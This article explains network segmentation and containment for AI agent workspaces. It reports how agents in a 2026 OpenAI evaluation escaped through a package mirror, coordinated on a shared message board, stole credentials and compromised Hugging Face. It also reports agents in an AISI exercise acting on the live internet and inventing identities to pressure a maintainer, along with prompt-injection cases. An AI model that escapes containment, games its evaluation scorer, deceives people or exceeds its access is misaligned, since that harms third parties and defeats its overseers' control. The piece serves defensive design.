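# Network segmentation for AI agent workspaces: keeping a compromised agent out of production, VPNs and administrative systems

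## Agent workspaces, network segments and lateral movement

Network segmentation divides a computer network into parts, called segments, so that traffic between them must pass a rule that can block it. Companies adopted it long before AI agents existed, to stop an intruder who had broken into one machine from reaching all the others. An AI agent is a language model with tools. The model chooses a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is complete or the budget runs out. Segmentation now also limits what an agent that runs code can reach, whether someone hijacks the agent or it oversteps its task on its own. The most important things to keep out of its reach are production databases, which hold a company's live records; the corporate virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted link through which staff reach internal systems;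 the administrative side of source control, where the company keeps its code; and root access to the company's cloud account, which carries nearly every permission.

### The workspace and where it runs

An agent workspace is the computing environment in which the agent runs commands, with its files, tools, network access and credentials. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists web browsing, code and shell execution, file and database access, outside services and messages to other agents among the common tools. A workspace for programming usually has a shell, which runs whatever commands the operating system permits, and a browser or a simpler tool for fetching web pages. It also has a package installer, which downloads other people's code and often runs part of it during installation. The workspace holds a copy of the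 company's code repository and a few access tokens. A token is a credential, which is any data that a system accepts as proof of who is asking, such as a password or cryptographic key.

What an agent can reach depends largely on where it runs. On a developer's laptop, the agent often runs under the developer's user account, so it can read any file the developer can, including saved cloud keys, and when the laptop joins the VPN, the agent usually does too. A hosted sandbox is a remote environment that a vendor or the company itself creates for a task and can delete afterwards. It starts nearly empty, and its reach depends on the connections and tokens it is given. A company cluster, a pool of servers that runs many programs side by side, falls in between. The agent's job may share a network with internal services, and the cluster may issue it an identity that other systems accept without a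 password. The laptop is the most exposed by default, but a sandbox that holds an administrator's token is no safer.

### A small example network

Suppose a firm has four segments. The workspace segment holds the agents. The services segment holds a package mirror (a local copy of public software packages) and the source-control server. The production segment holds the application and its customer database, and the management segment holds the administrators' workstations. A firewall stands between the segments and applies these rules, taking the first that matches:

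| Connection opened from | To | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Package mirror, encrypted web port | Allow |
| Agent workspace | Source-control server, encrypted web port | Allow |
| Management workstations | Cloud administration console, encrypted web port | Allow |
| Anywhere | Anywhere else | Refuse |

Each row is a firewall rule. The last row makes the rule set default-deny, meaning it blocks every connection not explicitly allowed, so the database is protected even if an administrator forgets to write a rule for it. The application and the database share a segment, so traffic between them never passes through this firewall.

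A connection is inbound or outbound depending on which side opens it. When the workspace downloads a file from the mirror, the connection is outbound, even though most of the data flows in. A workspace that refuses all inbound connections can therefore still receive instructions and send files out through a connection it opened itself.

Lateral movement means getting from one compromised system to others in the same or a connected network. An attacker who controls the agent cannot connect directly to the production database because no rule permits it. But the agent can connect to the package mirror, and if a flaw in the mirror lets the agent run commands there, the attacker can act from the services segment with whatever access the mirror has. Under the rules in the table, that adds little access. If an administrator had also added a rule letting the mirror write its usage records to the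 production database, the attacker would have an indirect path, which is a route to a forbidden system through a permitted one.

The cloud console is also dangerous because it belongs to the control plane, the interfaces through which administrators create or change machines, networks, permissions and deployments. An agent with a working control-plane credential and a route to that interface can change the firewall's rules instead of having to get past them. A design therefore has to name its prohibited transitions, the moves from one network segment or identity to another that it must make impossible or very hard.

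### From the perimeter to microsegmentation

In the older design, called perimeter security, a single firewall separated the company from the internet, and a machine on the inside could reach most other inside machines just because of its location. This design does little to stop lateral movement, since an intruder who infects one laptop faces few further restrictions. Agents make this weakness worse because they can fetch hostile material themselves, in a web page or package they had good reason to open, over a connection that the firewall allows.

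The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the alternative in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207, 2020). Under zero trust, a machine is not trusted just because of its location on the network. A policy decision point evaluates the identity and device behind each request for a resource, and a policy enforcement point in front of the resource then allows or refuses the connection. NIST compares the space behind an enforcement point to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and is trusted equally. Designers aim to make that space as small as possible.

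Microsegmentation does this on the network side by putting a single resource, or a small group of them, in a segment with its own enforcement point. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a planning guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), introduces the technique to federal civilian agencies. In its notice announcing the guide, CISA (2025) said microsegmentation reduces the attack surface, limits lateral movement and gives defenders a better view of small, isolated groups of resources. In the example network, each workspace would have its own segment, so that a hijacked agent could not reach agents in other workspaces, and a boundary would separate the application from its database.

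Neither idea solves the credential problem. NIST acknowledges in its publication that an intruder with valid credentials can still reach anything the account is allowed to reach, and an agent with a developer's token passes many identity checks as the developer. Network rules are useful partly because they can block a connection regardless of who appears to be making it.

### Why the design assumes a hostile agent

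Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text and do not reliably tell them apart. In a scenario that Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up. An attacker has put instructions for the AI in the project's description file, and the assistant carries them out in its shell. Filtering and clearer separation of roles help, but the survey judges them not yet reliable. It advises operators to assume that the agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches the model.

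A malicious package can do damage even if the model makes no mistake. If the installer runs the package's setup code, that code gets the agent's account, files and network access, and the model may never see it. Plugins carry the same risk, as does the software that connects the model to its tools. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite research that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 agent frameworks.

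The remaining danger is the agent's own pursuit of its task, which was the easiest of these dangers to dismiss until 2026. The best-known case is the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and reached production systems at the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, describes another case. It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

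Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by the intended route. These conditions explain part of the behaviour, but not the runs in which the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds. AISI could not establish how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. It stressed that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. The agent went out of bounds through the outbound internet access that AISI had left open.

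A connection from the workspace to the database carries the same addresses and credential whether an attacker wrote the instruction, a package opened the connection, or the model chose the database as a shortcut. An enforcement point such as a firewall cannot distinguish these cases, so its rules cannot depend on the agent behaving well. AISI drew the same lesson for its own tests, writing that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

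The design treats an agent as hostile even though agents mostly do as they should, and 112 of AISI's 122 runs produced no such action. This assumption is a design rule, not an estimate of how often agents misbehave. Applying it requires finding out which connections each task needs, and the agent keeps those connections, such as access to a package mirror.

### How far agents get inside a network

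The assumption would matter less if agents were poor at moving through networks. The longest public record of how well they do this comes from The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that AISI built with 4 subnets and about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, including reconnaissance, credential theft and lateral movement, and ending with extracting data from a protected internal database.

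AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack. AISI published further results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published more results in a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Reported | Complete attacks | Average steps, of 32 | Source |
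|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | not given | 16 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | not given | 11 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | CAISI |

By July, four closed models, those available only through their developers, had solved the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. CAISI did not name them. Ten attempts per model is a small sample, so the gap between 3 and 6 is weak evidence of a real difference. The overall trend is clearer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing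 budget, so each doubling produced a roughly similar gain, and saw no plateau. A run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes, not access tokens) cost only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards.

The Last Ones is an easy target in some respects. The agent starts with network access, the builders planted a path for it to find, no defender is watching, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, to address part of this criticism, and published the results on 1 December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy has no planted path. Its corporate, management and research systems are in three separate Active Directory forests (self-contained directories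 of accounts and permissions), and it has a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on the machines. The models started with a network connection but no domain credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

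Zero Energy lacks some defences that would make a real attack harder. It has no security team or incident response, and AISI had to turn off a Windows protection for stored credentials, according to Help Net Security. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and an average score of only 52% on its tests of evading detection. Zero Energy also lacks real users, a cloud identity provider and the neglected old systems that most companies own, all of which would make a real attack easier. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the range may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned against reading the result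 as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. On both ranges, AISI had told the models to attack, so the completion rates measure ability, not how often an agent on an ordinary task would try to attack.

The flaw in the test most relevant to segmentation was a misconfigured router, which accepted traffic from the models' starting machine as though it came from inside the network. The models could therefore reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. This weakens the result as a measure of breaking in from outside, but an agent workspace often starts inside the network, with a few internal services already in reach. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation in the next version and test the outside and inside starting positions separately.

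## How agents moved from a test environment into production in July 2026

OpenAI's agents could also reach an internal service when the July 2026 intrusion began. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the research model. The company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full capabilities.

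The agents crossed a series of boundaries to reach Hugging Face's production systems, usually by combining a software flaw with a connection or credential that existed for a legitimate purpose. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident.

| Boundary | First crossing in July | What let the agents through |
|---|---|---|
| Test container to the internet | 8 July, 00:06 | An internal package service with internet access |
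| Internet to a container at the cloud service Modal | 9 July, 08:30 | A customer's public application that ran submitted code |
| Outsider to Hugging Face account holder | 10 July, 09:41 | 14 user tokens exposed in a public dataset |
| Uploaded dataset to a production worker's files | 11 July, 04:38 | A flaw in how workers read datasets |
| Uploaded dataset to commands on a worker | 11 July, 16:07 | A flaw in how workers read dataset settings |
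| One worker to several clusters | Night of 11–12 July | Credentials within the worker's reach |
| Modal container to Hugging Face's VPN | 12 July, 22:59 | A VPN key stored in the cluster |

### The intended design

OpenAI ran each test in its own container, an isolated environment for running programs, and controlled the network separately from the container. The ExploitGym containers had no direct internet access. They got software packages through JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted inside its research network as a package mirror, much as in the example network above.

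The design had to stop an agent's container from reaching the internet or another agent's container. Both restrictions depended on Artifactory doing nothing except deliver packages. Artifactory had its own internet connection, which it needed to fetch packages, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory also does not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see what others were downloading. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them examine the agents' transcripts on its premises.

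### Out through the package service

Agents had found the weak point, Artifactory, well before July. On 8 May, an agent in a training run could not open the online documents its task required, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and others soon began using the service as a message board. They did not need a vulnerability to do this, because the shared credential let them write files. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a different flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. Within days they were running their own commands on the service, and on 4 July their traffic brought it down.

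OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online on 6 July, having removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and limited what agents could request. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight agents reached an open-source project's public bug tracker. They had found another unknown flaw in Artifactory less than two days after the rebuild. OpenAI had closed the flaws it knew about, but the containers could still reach Artifactory and Artifactory could still reach the internet, so one new flaw reopened the indirect path.

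On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access (full control) on the virtual machines that held their sandboxes. The second agent then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. Those controls evidently did not depend on the virtual machine, because the agent already controlled it. However, they blocked only the direct path, and the agent got out through Artifactory instead.

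### From the internet to Hugging Face's workers

The agents set up a base for the attack on Modal, a cloud service where customers run their own code. One customer had published an application for CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, that ran submitted code without requiring a login. The agents gained root access in this customer's container and relayed traffic through it. They also stored files in an account at another hosting service, using a credential that its owner had accidentally exposed online.

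The container at Modal had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster (Hugging Face, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*; summary reprinted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents instead got in through datasets, which Hugging Face accepts from its users and processes with programs called production workers. On 10 July an agent found 14 user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed uploads and posted them to the message board. The next morning, a specially built dataset caused a worker to return files from its own machine, including production credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, the agents used a second flaw to run commands on a worker.

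This boundary relied on the worker's own software, which should have treated an upload purely as data. A firewall in front of the workers would have blocked little, because the hostile datasets arrived by the same route as all the others. The agents then installed a program on the workers that fetched commands from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results. All of this traffic was outbound, so the agents did not need to open connections to the workers. They ran code on 41 production workers.

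### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face ran the workers on Kubernetes, software that starts and manages containers across a pool of machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods and gives each pod an identity for making requests. The agents went from a worker into a more privileged program, then gained root on the underlying machine. Shortly before midnight on 11 July, they used a worker's identity to read a credential belonging to Hugging Face's cluster-access tool, which listed about 54 destinations. Early on 12 July, agents created a pod with access to its host machine's files in one connected cluster and another pod in a second cluster.

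OpenAI says the agents went from running their first commands in a single worker pod to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. It describes the access through the cluster-access tool as equivalent to an administrator's but read-only, which means the agents could list what the cluster contained. The new pods are evidence that they could also make changes. Either way, a worker hardly needed a credential that led to other clusters in order to process datasets. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent had only a narrower credential from a worker's machine, and its requests for secrets and wider listings failed.

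The agents collected credentials for production databases, cloud accounts, and Hugging Face's messaging platform, source code and VPN. They used the VPN key to enrol the container at Modal in Hugging Face's corporate network, which it previously could not reach. They also downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they modified a private repository and triggered its automated build, but the change never reached production. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the benchmarks, along with operational records of search queries.

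Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including those at the outside base. Of these, 7,677 occurred on 11 July, according to the company figures cited in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Outside evidence supports the timing of the escalation. A security vendor retrieved 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories, and SC Media's *Dead drops in public* dates the uploads to between 17:01 on 11 July and 01:38 on 12 July.

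### Access to OpenAI's own cluster

OpenAI reports a separate series of attacks on its own infrastructure, which it says did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise. The most serious took place on 19 July. Agents escaped from one of Artifactory's containers by exploiting a publicly known flaw in the operating system, and gained root on the host machine. In another run the same day, agents based on a different internal model found key material and code left over from the earlier activity in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read without logging in. They used these to make themselves administrators of the service.

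From there the agents gained full administrative control of a Kubernetes cluster at OpenAI. They obtained tokens for the systems that manage its secrets, cloud permissions and automated builds, and read 956 secrets, including some credentials for its security monitoring. They also created public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines. OpenAI says this may have exposed a limited part of its research infrastructure. Its redesign aims to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

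The dates support OpenAI's claim that the events of 19 July did not help the attack on Hugging Face, because that intrusion had ended six days earlier. Instead, the agents reused material left behind by the earlier activity. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. Wijk and colleagues independently examined the agents' behaviour, but not the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

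OpenAI first learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, after asking the company to revoke some stolen credentials and finding that it had already done so. Willison (2026) recounts this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

### Controls that held

The block on direct outbound connections was the control that held most clearly, although the agents had a way around it. Access controls also limited the agents on 9 July, when they obtained access tokens from Artifactory without logging in but failed to turn them into administrator rights. However, the agents had already become administrators by another route on 26 June, and on 13 July they ran code inside Artifactory, stole the key it uses to sign tokens and became administrators again.

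Also from 9 July, an agent tried to get its own software into OpenAI's evaluation system. It caused Artifactory to store a container image, the packaged files from which a container starts, under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the poisoned image, but it does not credit a control with preventing this. If the system had started or restarted the target container, it could have downloaded and run the image automatically. The agents had already defeated the main safeguard, the link between a trusted name and its contents.

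Some boundaries outside OpenAI held too. The agents took over one customer's container at Modal, but Modal says its platform and the isolation between customers remained intact. Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages and found them clean, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### Why the agents attacked

The companies and the outside investigators agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation, but disagree about what they were looking for. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also writes that they looked for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the "flags", the pieces of data that prove success on a task. In their recorded reasoning,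 they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about this check, which OpenAI had apparently never implemented.

Wijk and colleagues probably explain the motive better than Hugging Face, because they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the purpose from commands and logs. But some activity was missing from their data, and they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

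Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Training also contributed, because OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could still use the earlier message board and reach the internet through Artifactory, and had sometimes rewarded the model for completing tasks by probing systems outside the task.

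In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that its product software and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. This suggests that ordinary deployments are much safer than the test was, but they still need containment. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and what a few discovered spread to hundreds of others through the message board.

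### Disagreements and corrections

OpenAI's July statement attributed the agents' internet access to one previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, while JFrog described a chain of several flaws. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted the discrepancy at the time. Sources also differed on how many flaws OpenAI was credited with reporting. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight in JFrog's release notes, while Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* gave nine. OpenAI's August report clears up much of the confusion by describing the different flaws that agents used on different dates. Some of the flaws OpenAI reported to JFrog came from its own later review, so the number reported is not the number used in the escape.

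JFrog says in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but does not date that event. If JFrog means the failure in early July, "fully patched" can only refer to the flaws known at the time, since agents escaped through a new one on 8 July and exploited another on 13 July. JFrog concludes that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, but the events at OpenAI are at least as strong evidence that the connections a service keeps after repair matter.

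JFrog also concludes from the message board that agents can turn a leftover upload credential into shared memory. That fits the board of May and June. But OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, and agents set up another board within days. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main board in July required only the permissions needed to install packages. Removing the credential therefore could not separate the agents while they all used the same service.

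Hugging Face corrected its account in two places. On 16 July, it said the agents had entered through two flaws that let them run code. In its 27 July report, it said that only one flaw let them run code and the other let them read files, which matches OpenAI's later chronology. Hugging Face also revised its description of Modal's role, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the revised version, it said that the agents had entered through a customer's unsecured application and that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised.

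## Mapping every path from a workspace to a protected system

The agents got from OpenAI's test containers to the internet through Artifactory, and they reached Hugging Face's private code with a stolen VPN key. A table of forbidden connections would not have shown either route, because it would have correctly listed the internet as closed to the containers and the code as closed to outsiders. OpenAI calls such routes "transitive paths" and warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack paths that stay hidden when a company assesses each weakness separately.

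What an agent can reach therefore depends on chains of steps. Security researchers compute these chains with attack graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one item to another means that control of the first can lead to control of the second. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) cites work by Phillips and Swiler (1998) and by Sheyner and colleagues (2002) as the classical examples.

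*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) leaves complex attack chains out of scope, on the grounds that defending against the most direct attacks also reduces the number of workable chains. Starting with direct attacks is reasonable, but OpenAI's agents escaped after the company had already blocked the direct route.

### Connections, credentials and content

A map of paths must include three kinds of link. The simplest is a permitted connection, which a designer can find in the firewall rules.

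A credential link runs from the system that stores a credential to the system that accepts it, and using it requires no software flaw. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility* notes that MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists using valid accounts as a way to move through a network. A credential works only from a machine that can connect to the system that accepts it, but an agent can copy the credential to such a machine. In July the agents routinely did this by posting tokens on their message board.

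A content link runs from the system that holds content to a system that pulls it and acts on it. These links are hard to see in firewall tables because the connection and the content travel in opposite directions. When a build server downloads a package from a mirror, the firewall rule points from the build server to the mirror, but the package, and any hostile code in it, moves the other way. The compromised workers at Hugging Face received their commands the same way.

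*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) credits Denning with the older idea of a "can-flow-to" relation between classes of information, which describes the direction in which content can move. The paper also cautions that a link inferred from permissions alone shows only a possible risk until someone connects it to a concrete workflow in which one party writes and the other reads. For a containment map, it is safer to keep a doubtful link until someone has ruled out such a workflow, because leaving out a real link can hide a whole path, which is worse than spending time checking an extra one.

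Content includes text as well as code. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's threat graph starts with an attacker-controlled web page, with an arrow to the agent that reads it. If one agent can write text that another agent reads, the map should include a content link between them.

At Cline, which makes a coding assistant, a shared cache linked two automated jobs. One job used Claude to sort problem reports from the public. According to Cline's post-mortem, it could only read the code repository and write to the reports, but it shared the cache with the nightly release job, which held the secrets for publishing new versions. Anyone who could plant instructions in a report could therefore place files in the cache for the release job to pick up. An accurate list of the sorting job's permissions would not have shown this route. Willison (2026) notes that withholding the publishing secrets from the sorting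 job should have limited the damage, but both jobs stored their packages under the same cache key. On 17 February 2026, someone used a publishing token that was still valid to release an unauthorised version of Cline's tool. According to the AI Incident Database, the intruder reportedly obtained the credentials by this route. Cline revoked the token the same day and found no evidence that user data was exposed.

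### The reachability algorithm

With the links in hand, the computation is short. It runs in rounds of steps 2 to 4, and within a round, steps 2 and 3 count only what the agent held when that round began:

1. Start with the hosts and credentials that the agent holds.
2. Look at every host that a held host may connect to. Add it if the agent can log in with a held credential, or if the designer assumes that the agent can exploit it.
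3. Add every host that pulls and acts on content the agent can alter, even if the agent cannot connect to that host.
4. Add the credentials stored on the new hosts.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The agent holds a host if it can run commands there or, for a database, read its records. A login that allows less, such as permission to propose a code change, does not count as holding the host. It may still let the agent change content that other hosts pull, which step 3 covers.

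The procedure always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one host and the network has a finite number of them. It can be this simple because it assumes the agent never loses access it has gained. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) makes the same assumption, which it calls monotonicity, that gaining a privilege never reduces an attacker's ability to launch further attacks. The paper's program, also called MulVAL, expresses each kind of step as a logical rule and derives everything that follows. The computation grows polynomially with the size of the network, whereas checking every possible sequence of events can grow exponentially. On a desktop PC of the time, MulVAL analysed 1,000 similar machines in under four seconds.

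Attackers can lose access they have gained, for example when a token expires or an administrator revokes it. A map that ignores this overstates the agent's reach, which is safer than understating it.

MulVAL is still in use. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses it to generate attack graphs and gives the resulting paths to an AI agent that tests networks by attacking them.

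### A worked network

An example network has five hosts: a sandbox where the agent works, a package mirror, a source-control server, a production database and a build runner. The runner fetches code and packages and turns them into a finished program. It also holds a deployment credential, which it uses to update the structure of the database when a new version goes out.

| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
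| Connection | Sandbox | Package mirror |
| Connection | Sandbox | Source-control server |
| Connection | Build runner | Package mirror |
| Connection | Build runner | Source-control server |
| Connection | Build runner | Production database |
| Credential for proposing code changes | Sandbox | Source-control server |
| Deployment credential | Build runner | Production database |
| Content: packages | Package mirror | Build runner |
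| Content: approved code | Source-control server | Build runner |

No rule connects the sandbox to the database, or even to the runner. The runner builds only code that a person has approved, so the agent can't use its credential to change what the runner pulls. But the mirror may have a flaw that the agent can exploit, as Artifactory did.

The first round adds the mirror, because the sandbox can connect to it and the designer has assumed the flaw. The agent can then alter packages, so the second round adds the runner and its deployment credential. This doesn't require a connection from the sandbox to the runner, because the runner connects to the mirror to fetch packages. The third round adds the database, which accepts the credential over a connection the runner already has.

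We can recompute the paths with each of two repairs. The first gives the runner its own mirror, which the sandbox cannot reach. The second keeps the shared mirror but removes the deployment credential from the runner.

| Round | Original network | Runner has its own mirror | Deployment credential removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mirror | Mirror | Mirror |
| 2 | Runner, deployment credential | Nothing | Runner |
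| 3 | Database | | Nothing |
| Database reached | Yes | No | No |

Both repairs protect the database. A separate mirror also keeps the agent from reaching the runner, as long as the new mirror does not fetch its packages from the old one (the later discussion of outbound traffic covers mirror design). If the credential is removed instead, the agent still controls the runner and can tamper with everything the runner builds.

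The comparison changes if the flaw is in the source-control server. The agent can connect to that server too, and from there it can alter the code that the runner pulls. A separate mirror then makes no difference. Repeating the computation for every combination of flaws gives the smallest combinations that expose the database:

| Design | Flaws sufficient to reach the database |
|---|---|
| Original network | Mirror alone, or source-control server alone |
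| Runner has its own mirror | Source-control server alone |
| Deployment credential removed | Database, plus either the mirror or the source-control server |
| Both repairs | Database and source-control server |

By this measure, removing the credential is the better single repair, because it raises the number of flaws an attacker needs from one to two. With the separate mirror, one flaw is still enough, though fewer flaws would work. But the example leaves out the application server, which normally installs what the runner builds and has its own login to the database. Adding that server to the map creates a content link from the runner to it, so one flaw is again enough under every design in the table. Deployments must also continue after the credential is removed, and if a separate service takes it over to apply the changes, that service goes on the map as another host.

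Ou and colleagues wrote a program that answers this kind of question by inserting an imaginary flaw into each piece of software in turn and reporting any that would break the security policy. It can also test every pair of flaws. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, testing single flaws took 12 seconds and testing pairs took 273 seconds.

### Which links to cut

A minimum cut is the smallest set of links whose removal separates two points. If both the mirror and the source-control server have flaws, the example has two routes from the sandbox to the runner, but both then use the step from the runner to the database, so that step is the minimum cut. It needs both a connection and a credential, so removing either is enough. Stopping the agent before it reaches the runner would require cutting two links. By Menger's theorem, from graph theory, the size of the minimum cut equals the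 largest number of routes that have no link in common. If two routes to a database have no link in common, cutting one link therefore cannot protect it.

A related method ranks points by how many paths pass through them. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) applies it to the findings of an AI agent that tests networks for weaknesses, and concludes that fixing the two highest-ranked steps would break more attack chains than fixing any single entry point. It also describes an easier repair that left parallel paths open. A high rank is a good reason to look at a point first, but it does not prove that closing the point would separate the workspace from the protected system, so the reachability computation is still needed afterward.

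Some links are also much harder to give up than others. Cutting the runner off from approved code would protect the database but stop all work. The usual method is to weight each link by how disruptive its removal would be, then find the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal blocks every path. But in a large network, nobody can assign millions of weights by hand.

At Microsoft Research, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied identity snowball attacks in *Heat-ray*. In these attacks, an intruder takes over one machine, uses the identities of the people logged in there to take over others, and repeats. Their graph covered one large organisation, with 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million links. They had no short list of systems to protect, because losing thousands of ordinary desktops was also unacceptable. They therefore used a sparsest cut, which looks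 for a few links whose removal splits the whole graph into large separate parts, instead of a minimum cut between two points. An administrator accepted or rejected the proposed changes, and the system learned from those answers which kinds of link people were willing to remove.

Before any changes, 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines could have started an attack that spread to more than 1,000 others. One round of changes cut this to 453, and ten rounds cut it to 41, a fall of 96%. The ten rounds took less than three hours of computing and review, in which the administrator's side accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals. Common-sense rules, which stripped administrative rights from the most dangerous groups and restricted powerful accounts to one machine each, still left more than 240 such machines.

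The 96% was calculated on a graph of the paths that Dunagan and colleagues knew about. Nobody tested it by attacking the organisation before and after. The comparison with the simpler rules is still informative because all the methods used the same data, and it favours analysing the whole network over fixing whatever looks worst locally.

Agent workspaces are easier in one respect, because the designer knows where the agent starts and which systems it must not reach, so an ordinary minimum cut applies. Current commercial practice also starts mainly from the target. BloodHound, the best-known tool of this kind, maps lateral movement in corporate Windows networks. Its maker, SpecterOps (2025), writes that the work almost always concentrates on restricting access to the most privileged identities.

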